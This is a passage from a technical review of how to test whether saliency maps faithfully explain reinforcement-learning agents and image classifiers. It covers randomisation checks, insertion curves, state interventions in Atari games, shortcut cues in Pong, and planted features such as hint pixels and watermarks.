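Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in the butterfly paper, avoids the saturation problem by adding up the gradients along a path from a baseline, often a black image, to the real image. For the traffic light, it recovers the full 0.993. But the method multiplies the result for each pixel by the difference between that pixel and the baseline. A black pit in a platform game therefore gets a score of zero against a black baseline, even if the pit is the only reason the agent jumps. Sarpong and Commey also cite work in which changing the baseline from zero to the average input reversed the sign of most features' scores.

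### Information from earlier frames

Greydanus and colleagues blurred only the current frame, so their maps could not show what the Pong agent remembered. The same limitation applies to any policy with a recurrent layer. Suppose a maze agent passes a sign pointing left at frame 10 and reaches a fork at frame 30, when nothing on the screen indicates which way to go. Hiding the walls may shift the margin slightly, so the map highlights the walls and misses the sign that determined the choice.

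A researcher can test whether the sign influenced the choice by reversing the sign at frame 10 and running the network through all the frames up to the fork. If the margin for left goes from 2 to −2, the sign determined the choice. In that case, the map of frame 30 was correct about that frame but did not explain why the agent went left.

This test gets complicated if the reversed sign makes the agent move differently at frame 15, because the recorded frames after that no longer match what it would have seen. The researcher can feed in the recorded frames anyway, which gives the policy an inconsistent history, or let the game continue, but then the agent may not reach the same fork. Agents without a recurrent layer are easier to examine. Those in the benchmark by Huber and colleagues receive the last four frames as one input, so altering all four covers all the information they use to choose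 an action.

### Randomising the network

If a saliency map describes what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test saliency methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the output and working down until the whole network was random. After each stage, they redrew the map and compared it with the original. In other trials, they randomised only one layer.

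Plain gradient maps changed substantially, as did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer to mark broad regions. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same picture however much of the network was random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. Such maps can look convincing because people often expect the evidence to be at an object's outline.

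Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. In its maps of a photograph of a bird, the bird was still recognisable after several stages of randomisation. The maps from before and after randomisation remained similar when Adebayo and colleagues compared pixel brightness, ignoring the sign of each score. When they included the signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The method multiplies the gradients by the input, so the input's shape remains visible even when the gradients are meaningless. Sarpong and Commey list Integrated Gradients as passing the test, which is defensible if the signs count. But many overlays show only brightness, and a viewer could easily mistake a random network's map for a trained network's.

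Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the labels, then compared their saliency maps with those of normally trained networks. Guided Backpropagation maps from the shuffled-label networks still highlighted plausible parts of the image, although these networks had learned no real connection between images and labels.

Huber and colleagues applied the weight test to 1,000 frames from each of four Atari games. Most of the perturbation methods depended clearly on the weights, except the original method of Greydanus and colleagues, which was insensitive to the last layer, as noted earlier. LIME, which divides the screen into patches of similar pixels and estimates the effect of each, also seemed to fail on one of the three measures of similarity. This was probably because LIME used the same patches for every version of the network,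 so the edges between patches stayed in place while the patches' scores changed. A method can therefore fail the test because of how the researcher compares the maps.

The test can rule out a method that ignores the network, but passing it doesn't show that a map of a particular frame is correct. Sarpong and Commey describe the test as necessary but not sufficient. For example, a program that used the network's weights to generate random specks would pass, since new weights would give new specks. The plain gradient, which rates the traffic light at 0.034, also passes.

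### Uncovering the screen in order

Insertion and deletion curves test the map's ranking of pixels against the network's behaviour. For a deletion curve, a researcher hides the pixels from most to least salient and records the output after each step. If the map is faithful, the output should fall quickly. For an insertion curve, the researcher starts with a hidden screen and uncovers the pixels in the same order, and the output should rise quickly. The area under each curve summarises the result.

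Huber and colleagues used only insertion, because deletion closely resembles how perturbation methods create their maps. They trained agents with DQN, an algorithm that learns a Q-value for each action, on Ms. Pacman, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. DQN plays Space Invaders and Breakout very well and the other two badly, so the benchmark covers both strong and weak policies. The screens were 84 by 84 pixels, and each step uncovered 84 pixels, about 1.2% of the image.

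Huber and colleagues tested SARFA, the method of Greydanus and colleagues, LIME, occlusion and RISE. Occlusion hides one square at a time and measures the Q-value of the chosen action, while RISE hides many random combinations of areas and averages the results. To give each method a fair chance, they tried 4,918 combinations of settings on ten varied frames and kept the best that took no more than three seconds per map. They then ran the insertion test on 1,000 frames per game, once with the hidden areas filled with black and once with random noise.

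The table gives average scores for the advantage of the chosen action, from the benchmark's 2021 preprint. Higher is better, and the last column gives the scores for a random map. The LIME column is for one of the three variants tested.

| Game | Hidden with | Occlusion | Greydanus | SARFA | RISE | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pacman | black | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
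| Ms. Pacman | noise | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Space Invaders | black | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Space Invaders | noise | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Frostbite | black | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Frostbite | noise | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Breakout | black | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
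| Breakout | noise | −0.42 | −1.52 | −0.92 | 0.85 | −0.05 | −0.76 |

With black, SARFA scored highest in three of the four games. With noise, no method beat the random map in Space Invaders or Frostbite. But small differences in the noise rows don't mean much. The Space Invaders scores varied so widely from frame to frame that each average is uncertain by roughly 0.1. The uncertainty is probably larger than that, because frames from the same game are not independent.

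The reversal seems to have happened because the original versions of SARFA and occlusion used black to make their maps. When Huber and colleagues switched SARFA to blurring, its score in the noise test rose from −0.74 to 1.12 in Ms. Pacman and from 0.20 to 0.73 in Frostbite, but its scores in the black test fell to about the level of a random map. Switching occlusion to grey squares had a similar effect. In Ms. Pacman, its noise score on the Q-value rose from 0.54 to 2.98, while its performance in the black test collapsed.

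So a good insertion score partly reflects a match between the altered images used to make the map and those used to test it. In most of these games the background is close to black, so covering an object with a black patch is nearly the same as removing it. The black results are therefore somewhat more informative about the game as the agent normally sees it. This wouldn't hold in a game where many objects are black.

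The advantage also has a weakness as a test of one disputed action. Huber and colleagues calculated it by subtracting the average Q-value of all the actions from the chosen action's Q-value, so it can rise even as another action's Q-value overtakes the chosen one's. To see whether the policy would still choose the same action, one has to check the action margin at each step.

### Masking regions in driving and robot policies

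A simpler check is to hide one highlighted region and see whether the action changes. Kim and Canny did this in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (2017) for a network that predicts a steering angle from a camera image. The network's attention layer gives more weight to some parts of the image than to others, which produces a kind of saliency map as the network runs. They grouped the heavily weighted areas into clusters, masked the clusters, and discarded those that had no real effect on the steering prediction. They tested the method on about 16 hours of driving from three sets of recordings.

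Some of the attended areas influenced the steering and others did not. An attention map can be unfaithful even though its weights are part of the network's calculation, because later layers may hardly use the features from a heavily weighted region. Sarpong and Commey make a related point about language models, where quite different attention patterns can produce almost the same prediction.

Masking clusters separately has the same weakness as the maze example. If the left and right lane markings give the same information, masking either one may leave the steering unchanged, and the filter would then discard both. Masking them together would reveal that the policy depends on them. The filter is therefore more reliable when it keeps a region than when it discards one, but masking a kept region may have changed the steering only because the mask was unnatural.

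The robot-steering paper *STAR* measures both the effect of masking objects and the gradient of the planned action. These measurements complement each other because they tend to fail for different reasons. Suppose masking a cup makes a robot arm reach elsewhere, but the gradient over the cup is almost zero. The cup's effect on the action may be saturated, so the gradient map doesn't show it. Or the mask may have created a shape that wasn't in the policy's training data, making the cup's apparent importance an artefact. Replacing the cup with several realistic backgrounds would help distinguish the two. If the arm reaches elsewhere every time, saturation is the better explanation.

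### When the checks disagree

A map can pass one of these tests and fail another even if every measurement is exact. The definitions of the three faithfulness measures that Shanklin and colleagues compare show why. Let s be a score, such as the chosen action's probability or margin, and let R be the highlighted region.

sufficiency = s(full input) − s(input with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(full input) − s(input with R removed)

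A good map has a low sufficiency score, meaning that R supports the output almost as well as the full input does, and a high comprehensiveness score, meaning that removing R weakens that support. The third measure, infidelity, should also be low, and applies to maps that give each feature a number. It uses those numbers to predict how far the score will drop after a perturbation, and averages the squared error over a chosen set of perturbations.

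In the maze with the arrow, the lamp and the pellet, suppose one map highlights the arrow and another highlights the pellet:

| Map | Margin with only the region kept | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Margin with the region removed | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Pellet | −1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The arrow map scores higher on sufficiency because the arrow is enough to send the agent left and the pellet is not. The pellet map scores higher on comprehensiveness because removing the pellet lowers the margin and removing the arrow doesn't. Both results are correct, since the two metrics measure different things.

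Infidelity can rank the same two maps differently depending on which perturbations the researcher uses. For example, suppose one map gives the arrow, lamp and pellet scores of 0, 0 and 1, and another gives them their Shapley values of 2, 2 and 1. If the perturbations remove one object at a time, the map with the zeros predicts every result perfectly, while the Shapley map has an average squared error of about 2.7. If the researcher adds a perturbation that removes the arrow and the lamp together, the map with the zeros predicts no change, but the margin drops by 4. Its average squared error is now 4 and the Shapley map's is 2, so the ranking reverses.

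Shanklin and colleagues prove the general point with a model that has four on-or-off features and a score of 20 when all are on. They compare three explanations, each of which ranks a different pair of features highest:

| Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
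| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation ranks first on one measure. Switching on a feature never lowers the model's score, so the conflict doesn't depend on features that help in some combinations and hurt in others.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures of faithfulness share a standard, which is that an explanation must make a correct claim about the model's behaviour. They reject the view that only one of the measures captures faithfulness, and also the view that all of them measure the same quantity imperfectly. But the same explanation can be read as different claims. A highlighted region could mean that the output depends on this region, or that this region is enough to produce the output. A set of numbers could be a prediction of how much the score will change, or just a ranking. The general demand for faithfulness doesn't settle which claim is meant, which changes to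 compare, or how to combine the results.

This seems right about sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which measure different things in the maze, but it is less clear that it explains all the disagreement in practice. When Huber and colleagues got opposite rankings from black and noise, part of the reason may have been that the two tests asked different questions, since removing an object isn't the same as replacing it with static. But part of it was probably the policy responding arbitrarily to images unlike those it was trained on, which is closer to measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues allow that the choice of replacement could count as either, and stating that choice openly doesn't make it a good one.

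Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that disagreement between maps is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods make the same choices about what counts as absent, what to compare with, and which perturbations to use. Otherwise, two maps of the same frame may differ because they measure different things. Maps should therefore be compared under the same settings before a disagreement is taken as a sign of a problem in the policy.

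### Settling the claim before the test

For a disputed frame, this means writing down what the map is supposed to show before testing it. Consider again the Pong frame in which the agent's paddle was bright and the ball was dark. Someone who says that the ball "did not matter" could mean any of these:

- The agent would have made the same move if the ball had been missing from this frame. The test is to remove the ball from the current frame and check whether the action margin stays above zero.
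- The agent did not use the ball at any point in choosing the move. The test has to alter the ball in earlier frames too, and must also alter anything that carries the same information, such as the opponent's paddle.
- The agent's own paddle was enough to determine the move. The test is to keep the paddle, hide everything else, and see whether the move stays the same.

The answers can differ without contradicting one another. A policy that remembers the ball's path could pass the first test and fail the second.

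The comparison frame has to be chosen just as carefully. In Pong the ball disappears briefly after each point, so the policy may respond to a frame without a ball as it would to the pause before a serve. The result would then show how the agent behaves between points, rather than why it made a particular move during play. To explain why the paddle went up instead of down, a better comparison is a frame in which the ball is lower but everything else is the same. Editing pixels can approximate that frame, but changing the game's state and redrawing the screen produces it more cleanly.

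The researcher should also decide in advance which output to measure and what result would count against the map. Otherwise, in the maze, someone defending the pellet map could report its comprehensiveness while someone who preferred the arrow map reported its sufficiency, and both figures would be correct.

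## Changing the game instead of the pixels

Blurring the ball in Pong creates a picture that the game would never draw. In a state intervention, the researcher instead moves the ball inside the simulator and lets the game draw the screen as usual.

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) distinguishes blurring from state interventions by where the change is made. A game keeps a state, which includes the position of everything in play, and draws the screen from that state. Blurring changes the screen after the game has drawn it, so the result may be off-distribution. A state intervention changes what the screen depicts, and the game draws the new screen by its usual rules.

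State interventions can also show how the ball affects the agent's choice, whereas blurring the ball can show only that it matters. A researcher can place the ball at ten different heights, redraw the screen each time, and see whether the agent's preferred move switches from "down" to "up" as the ball rises. The researcher can also continue the game from the altered state to see what the agent does next.

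But an agent may not have seen every screen the game can draw. A Breakout agent that always digs through the same corner of the wall may never have seen a hole in the opposite corner, and its response to one may be as arbitrary as its response to a blur.

### Three kinds of intervention

Atrey and colleagues classify interventions by what they change. The last column of the table covers the concept a claim is about, such as "there is a tunnel in the wall".

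| Intervention | Changes the pixels | Changes the game state | Changes the concept in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion, such as a blur or added noise | yes | no | no |
| Semantics-preserving, such as mirroring the scene | yes | yes | no |
| Fat-hand, such as teleporting the player | yes | yes | yes |

In causal modelling, a "fat-hand" intervention is one meant to change one thing that also changes others that matter. Most saliency methods distort pixels, but people who read the maps usually want to know about balls, tunnels and enemies, and a change in pixels may not correspond to a change in any of these.

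An edit's category depends on the claim being tested. Mirroring a Breakout wall keeps the tunnel but moves it from the right side to the left. The edit therefore suits a claim about tunnels in general, but it would be fat-handed in a test of a claim that assumes the tunnel's side stays the same.

### Stating a claim that a test can refute

Atrey and colleagues recommend writing every interpretation of a map in the same form:

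*X* is salient ⟹ the agent has learned *R*, resulting in *B*

X is a set of concepts, R is what the agent has supposedly learned to represent, and B is its behaviour over many frames. For example, one might claim that because the bricks are salient, the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, so it moves the paddle to hit the ball towards the tunnel. This claim can be tested by moving the tunnel. If the agent recognises tunnels, the saliency should move too.

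Few researchers had tested such predictions. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found that 11 of them used saliency maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about agents. In all 46, the researchers took the bright area to be the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained the agent's behaviour. They gave further experimental evidence for only three claims (7%). In one of the three experiments, researchers suspected that a Ms. Pacman agent had memorised its route, so they added a pellet beside the route. The agent didn't eat the pellet. The untested claims include all four that Greydanus and colleagues made about Pong, one of which was that the agent had overfitted to its opponent.

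The 7% figure depends on counting claims rather than papers. One paper supplied 17 of the 46 claims, and two of the 11 papers reported an experiment. The survey also covers only papers published by 2019. Even so, untested interpretation was the norm.

Atrey and colleagues also call some of the claims unfalsifiable, such as the claim that a Seaquest agent mistook a diver for an enemy. But this one seems testable. If the agent treats divers as enemies, replacing the diver with an enemy in the same place should not change whether it fires.

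### The Breakout tunnel

Atrey and colleagues ran their own tests in Toybox, a reimplementation of several Atari games that lets researchers set any part of the game's state. They trained agents without memory on Breakout and Amidar using A2C, an algorithm that learns a policy and a value estimate together. They made three kinds of saliency maps: the perturbation maps of Greydanus and colleagues, the object maps of Iyer and colleagues, and gradient maps.

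In Breakout, a tunnel lets the ball reach the top layers of bricks, and a well-known interpretation is that agents learn to aim for it. Consistent with this, the saliency map of one frame was bright around the tunnel. But when Atrey and colleagues mirrored the wall, the bright area did not reappear around the tunnel in its new position, even when they mirrored the ball and paddle as well. The tunnel area also became dimmer when they slid the bricks left and brighter when they slid them right. They concluded that the brightness depended heavily on location, not just on the presence of a tunnel.

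This undermines the claim that the agent had learned about tunnels in general, but it leaves two explanations. People may have misread the map, which was bright for a reason unrelated to aiming, perhaps partly because the same overlay included the value map. Or the map may have been right, and the agent aimed at tunnels, but only on the side where it usually dug them.

The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball. A better test would restart the game many times from the original frame and from the mirrored one, and compare how often the ball enters the tunnel with how often it hits the same spot in an unbroken wall. If the agent aimed at the original tunnel but not at the mirrored one, its skill would be limited to that side. If it aimed at neither, the popular reading of the map would be wrong. If it aimed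 at both, the change in saliency would be weak evidence about its behaviour.

Even a one-sided skill might not be much of a fault. In ordinary Breakout, an agent digs its own tunnels, so an agent that always digs on the right doesn't need to recognise a tunnel on the left.

### The score display in Amidar

Amidar is a game like Pac-Man in which the player covers a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The saliency maps highlighted the on-screen score about as brightly as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues suspected that the agent was using the score to guide its route. This could work because the game is deterministic, so the score can indicate how far the agent is along a familiar route.

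They changed the number on the display in four ways and recorded the agent's reward and the saliency of the display over the first 1,000 steps, averaged over 50 runs. They then calculated the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency, both relative to the unaltered game:

| Change to the displayed score | Object maps | Perturbation maps | Gradient maps |
|---|---|---|---|
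| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | not given |
| Changed to a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed at a number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Started at 3,000 and lowered by 1 to 20 at every step | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

The altered displays made the agent play worse to varying degrees, usually because it died early. Yet the saliency of the display changed over time almost as it did in the normal game.

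Atrey and colleagues write that all but one of the object-map correlations are statistically insignificant, but in their table only the fixed-score correlation is insignificant. This hardly affects the argument, since even a correlation of 0.274 accounts for less than 8% of the variation. That correlation may also be inflated, because when an agent died early, they froze its reward and set the saliency to zero, which can lower both measures together relative to the normal game.

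They conclude that correlation does not imply causation. That is an odd conclusion here, because the experiment showed that the display *does* affect how the agent plays. The map reflected a real dependence on the display, but it could not show what form that dependence took.

Suppose the agent goes left at a junction when the display reads 40 and right when it reads 50. Blurring the display might disturb the logits equally in both cases, so the display would be equally bright on the saliency map even though the agent makes opposite moves. An agent's play can therefore get worse while its saliency map stays the same. For the invented maze agent, the score display was bright but had no effect on its choice. The map may look the same for both agents, but they can be distinguished by changing the number and checking whether the move changes.

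How the Amidar agent used the score is still unclear. Atrey and colleagues identify the two changes that scrambled the order of the scores as the ones that degraded play. If the agent had memorised a move for each score, a frozen score should have done just as much damage, so this is weak evidence against a simple lookup table. But the sudden jumps in score may themselves have disrupted the network. A cleaner test would substitute a score that the same agent normally sees a few seconds earlier or later, so that every number on the screen is familiar.

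### Enemies near and far

In the Amidar maps, enemies also seemed to become brighter as they approached the player. This suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues recorded the distance and saliency of five enemies over 1,000 frames. They then moved salient enemies closer to the player or farther away and measured their saliency again.

They report no correlation in either case, but their tables show some. In the perturbation maps, all five enemies were somewhat brighter when they were closer, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. In the object maps, one enemy showed a similar pattern (−0.275) and another showed a weak opposite one (0.119). So the visual impression that started the investigation had some basis.

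When the researchers moved the enemies, the pattern mostly disappeared. The object-map correlations fell to between −0.06 and 0.04, and in the perturbation maps only one enemy still had a statistically significant correlation, a weak −0.126. Distance therefore probably didn't cause most of the brightness. Perhaps enemies tended to come close in parts of the board where the agent's choice was sensitive to everything on the screen. The initial correlation strengthens the case for state interventions, because watching the game longer would only have confirmed the mistaken impression.

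The experiment still doesn't show whether the agent avoids enemies. Atrey and colleagues didn't report whether the agent turned away when they moved an enemy closer. An agent could respond correctly to nearby enemies without its saliency map becoming brighter, for instance if the cue is already saturated. Moving an enemy also changes which passage it blocks, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of distance.

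### Exploratory or explanatory?

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring what an agent might be doing but not for explaining it. They say the maps don't reliably reflect causal relationships between concepts and behaviour.

Later researchers have largely accepted this. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites the 7% figure as evidence of after-the-fact storytelling, and grants that saliency alone can't establish whether a policy uses a feature. In response, it makes the maps more systematic by adding up the saliency on each object over a fixed set of screens, following the totals during training, and comparing agents under controlled conditions. Because the screens stay the same, any change in the totals must come from the network's weights. The paper also runs behavioural tests, such as changing the colours in Breakout,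 and reports that differences between the saliency profiles corresponded to measurable differences in behaviour.

A saliency map can go beyond exploration and contribute to an explanation if an experiment supports it. Still, the behavioural test provides most of the evidence, as Atrey and colleagues would expect.

Their broader warning that the maps can't be trusted is reasonable advice, but it goes further than their results support. They tested three hypotheses on two games and chose the hypotheses by looking for atypical, interesting or popular patterns, so their results can't show how often maps mislead people. In one of the three cases, the map correctly pointed to something that affected the agent's play and that few people would have thought to check.

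### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The best-known later example of a misleading cue is the opponent's paddle in Pong. Suspicion of this cue dates from at least *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021), which describes a custom version of the game with two computer opponents. One followed the ball only when it was approaching, and the other followed it all the time, as the Atari opponent does. Agents trained against the constant follower learned better policies, often scoring 21 points after about 6,000 training iterations. The paper suggests they were using the opponent's paddle as an extra clue to the ball's position. But the constant follower may also have been easier to beat for some other reason.

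Delfosse and colleagues, who describe the problem as previously unknown, had more direct evidence. Some of their agents choose actions with a decision tree, a readable series of yes-or-no tests on named quantities. The Pong tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The opponent's paddle follows the ball closely enough to indicate where it is, and Delfosse and colleagues point out that the paddle may be the more reliable cue because the ball flickers in the Atari version.

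Hiding the opponent reduced the agents to the level of random play. To check whether Pong is simply harder without seeing the opponent, Delfosse and colleagues trained tree agents that never received the opponent's position. These agents averaged 17.5 points in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for those that did receive it, and they could also play the hidden-opponent version. So a good player doesn't need to see the opponent, and the original agents failed because they had learned to rely on its position.

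### A lazy opponent

Hiding the opponent's paddle changes the picture but not how the opponent plays. *HackAtari* (2024), a set of modified Atari games, includes a version of Pong that changes how the opponent plays instead. The opponent remains visible, but after returning the ball it stands still until the agent hits the ball.

In their 2025 paper on simplified games, Blüml and colleagues edit an Atari game's memory while it runs, because the source code is not public. They found the memory cell that stores the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever its value shows that the ball is moving towards the agent, they overwrite the opponent's vertical position with its previous value, so the game itself draws a motionless paddle. The paddle therefore stops indicating the ball's height just when the agent needs it.

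A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, and the score is the difference between the two sides' points. Against the lazy opponent, the average score fell from 19 to −15 for DQN agents and from 18 to −15 for agents trained with PPO, another common algorithm. Scores for three other algorithms dropped by 18 to 37 points. Only IMPALA, which used a more complex network, had a drop within the margin of error, from 9 to 6.

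The lazy opponent should be easier to beat. Blüml and colleagues tested about 130 people on 15 altered games, and people's scores rose in 13 of them, including Pong. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since everyone played the altered version last, but it is unlikely to explain such a large gap between people, who did better, and most of the agents, which did worse.

Blüml and colleagues argue more generally that an agent that fails at an easier version of its game must have learned a shortcut. This is convincing for Pong, where the change targets a particular cue, but less so for Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road. When the researchers stopped all the cars, the DQN agents' score dropped from 27 to 0. This shows that the policy doesn't generalise, but not which cue it had relied on. A screen full of stationary cars may just have been too unfamiliar.

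### Same score, different cues

*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper with the same first author, compares PPO agents that all play ordinary Pong perfectly but were trained on different inputs. Some saw the usual grey image, others saw an image with everything except the objects masked out, and others received only a list of numbers describing the objects.

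| What the agent receives | Ordinary Pong | Lazy opponent | Hidden opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 21 | −4.4 | not reported |
| Image with the background masked out | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| White boxes in place of the objects | 21 | 11.3 | 21 |
| List of object properties | 21 | −21 | −20.9 |

These differences don't show up in the scores in ordinary Pong. The agents that received a list of objects depended almost completely on the opponent, while those that saw the masked image hardly depended on it. Delfosse and colleagues had presented their readable, object-based agents as a way to find and fix the problem. In the masking paper, Blüml and colleagues reply that such symbolic descriptions aren't necessary, since masking the image was enough.

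Their results support that, but their explanation is more speculative. They suggest that image networks are good at detecting things that are close together, such as a ball about to hit a paddle, and that masking helps the network use the ball. But Pong's background is already nearly plain, so it isn't obvious why removing it should make so much difference.

These experiments also provide better evidence about policies than about individual frames. A game score combines thousands of decisions, and an agent that usually follows the opponent's paddle may still use the ball in some situations. To test a disputed frame, a researcher would move only the opponent's paddle, redraw the screen and check the action margin, then put the paddle back and do the same with the ball.

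### What state interventions can't isolate

Even a careful change to a game usually affects several things. The lazy opponent gives the agent a misleading cue, but it also starts its next return from a different place, which changes the rally. Hiding the opponent doesn't change the rally, but it creates a screen that the agent never saw in training. Both changes hurt agents that had learned to follow the paddle, and their side effects differ, so the agents' reliance on the paddle explains the harm better than either side effect does.

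*JAXtari* (2026), a newer set of editable Atari games, offers more ways to check. Its version of Pong can move the opponent at random, shift it sideways or keep the displayed score at zero. A randomly moving opponent is still visible and moving, but its position no longer indicates the ball's height. It also plays differently from the original opponent.

The side effect can account for the whole result. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to her child while monkeys attack her. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys, which earns more reward than rescuing the child. When Blüml and colleagues later removed the monkeys and other dangers in their study of simplified games, PPO agents' scores fell from about 13,500 points to 0. This change took away the agents' main source of points as well as the danger. The drop shows that the agents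 had not learned to rescue the child, but it doesn't show that they had misread the screen.

Memory causes a different problem. If a researcher moves the ball in front of a recurrent agent, the agent's memory still holds the old position, and each further edit adds another contradiction. Atrey and colleagues say their method would not work well for repeated interventions on such agents. The problem is milder for agents that receive the last four frames. Immediately after the edit, three of those frames still show the old position, so the ball seems to jump. The researcher can avoid this by starting the altered scene a few frames earlier, so that all four frames agree.

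Many systems have no simulator that a researcher can edit in this way. Atrey and colleagues point out that editing the image can approximate some changes, and that they could have moved the Breakout bricks like this. That is feasible for flat bricks on a plain background. In a car's camera image, moving a pedestrian also means moving the shadow, filling in the street behind and changing what the pedestrian hides, and any mistake could itself change the car's steering.

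## Policies with a planted fault

When a saliency map looks wrong, researchers usually don't know which cue the policy relies on. To get around this, they can add a cue to the training data that reveals the right answer, check that the trained model depends on it, and then draw the map. If the map doesn't highlight a cue that the model depends on, the map is wrong.

Researchers can easily forget to check whether a network uses the feature they planted. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) imagine a network that learns to detect cancer from the X-rays of two hospitals. One is a cancer centre that stamps the time on its images, so the stamp predicts cancer. The network may learn to use the stamp, or it may rely on the medical signs instead. A saliency map that doesn't highlight the stamp is wrong if the network uses it, but correct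 if the network relies only on the medical signs.

### Hint pixels

Greydanus and colleagues trained Atari agents to imitate a strong expert agent. At the top of every frame, they added a few "hint pixels" that encoded the expert's most probable action. The easiest way to imitate the expert was to copy the hint. They trained control agents the same way but with random hints, so these agents had to learn from the game itself.

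The researchers stopped training after three million frames, when all the agents had average scores at or above human level. They couldn't tell the agents with real hints from the other group by watching them play, but the saliency maps differed clearly in all three games tested. The maps of the agents with real hints were bright over the hint pixels.

The control agents make this result much stronger. Blurring a row of bright pixels at the edge of the screen might disturb any network, whether or not it had learned to use them. Since the control agents saw similar pixels and had different maps, the saliency on those pixels probably reflects what the agents had learned.

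Greydanus and colleagues say the result validates their method because it picked out regions they already knew to be important. But they don't report removing or scrambling the hints, so they didn't know what the agents they had trained actually used. The agents probably did depend heavily on the hints, which were easy to copy, but how heavily is less clear because the maps also highlighted the ball in some frames. The agents may have learned some of the game too, or the ball may have had no influence on their moves. One could find out by showing an agent the hint for "left" when the expert would go right and seeing which way it goes.

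The hint pixels were also easy to detect because they were always in the same place, away from the objects in the game, and were enough on their own to determine the action. A redundant cue, such as the opponent's paddle in Pong, is harder to detect. A cue spread over the whole screen, such as its overall brightness, would be harder still, because blurring a patch hardly changes the patch's average brightness.

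Three games are also a small sample. A method that detected such cues only 37% of the time would still succeed in all three about 5% of the time.

### Forcing an image classifier to use the cue

Zhou and colleagues found a way to guarantee that a model depends on a planted feature, though they used image classifiers rather than agents. They took photographs of two similar bird species and reassigned the labels at random, so that nothing about the birds predicted the label. They then altered every image with one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark, dimming the centre or shifting the colours in a stripe. A classifier that ignored the alteration would average 50% accuracy, and its chance of reaching 95% on 200 test images would be practically zero. A classifier that reaches 95% must therefore be using the alteration.

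They trained 100 classifiers with five kinds of alteration, and 70% of the classifiers passed 95%. They drew maps for these with five methods and measured the share of each map's saliency that fell inside the altered region. This share should have been close to 100%, but no method achieved that consistently. SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, did best. When the altered region covered 40% of the image, SHAP placed an average of 69% of the saliency there, compared with the 40% expected from a random map.

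This is a strict measure, because faint scores outside the region add up. Suppose a watermark covers 5% of an image and each of its pixels scores ten times as high as a pixel elsewhere. Only about 34% of the saliency then falls on the watermark, although a viewer would spot it at once. So the low figures don't mean a person would have missed the cue every time.

Other results are harder to excuse. The methods did much better with some alterations than with others, and most of them did not consistently highlight an alteration more as the classifier's accuracy rose during training. SHAP highlighted watermarks more when they were larger, but people need maps most for the cues they would otherwise overlook.

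Zhou and colleagues also varied how well the birds predicted the label. If each label stays correct with probability *r*, a classifier can reach an accuracy of about *r* from the birds alone. For a perfect classifier, Shapley values assign at least 1.5 − *r* of the credit to the alteration, which is 100% when *r* is 0.5 and 70% when *r* is 0.8. SHAP's scores for watermarks fell as *r* rose, but its scores for the other alterations showed no such trend.

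### When the cue is something missing

In the watermark experiments, a classifier could recognise one class by the watermark and the other by its absence, so Zhou and colleagues counted saliency in the watermark's usual area as correct for both classes. The maps often highlighted this area better when the watermark was present than when it was missing. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network detects the watermark if there is one and otherwise defaults to the other class. They add that a perturbation method can easily hide a watermark but is less likely to create one.

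*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a similar failure. The experimenters put a red square in the corner of the training images of sheep but left the test images unaltered. The classifier often mistook the test sheep for cows. A GradCAM map of one of these test images could not reveal the square, because the image had no square. The experimenters saw it only when they traced the prediction back to the training images that had most influenced it.

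An agent can also rely on the absence of something. Suppose an agent walks forward whenever it sees no enemy. Blurring a patch of plain background doesn't change the patch, so it always gets a score of zero on a map like those of Greydanus and colleagues. A researcher has to put an enemy there to reveal the dependence.

### Faults with and without a location

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) compared two kinds of fault in image classifiers to learn which faults a saliency map can expose. The study was broader than Adebayo's earlier work on randomising a network's weights.

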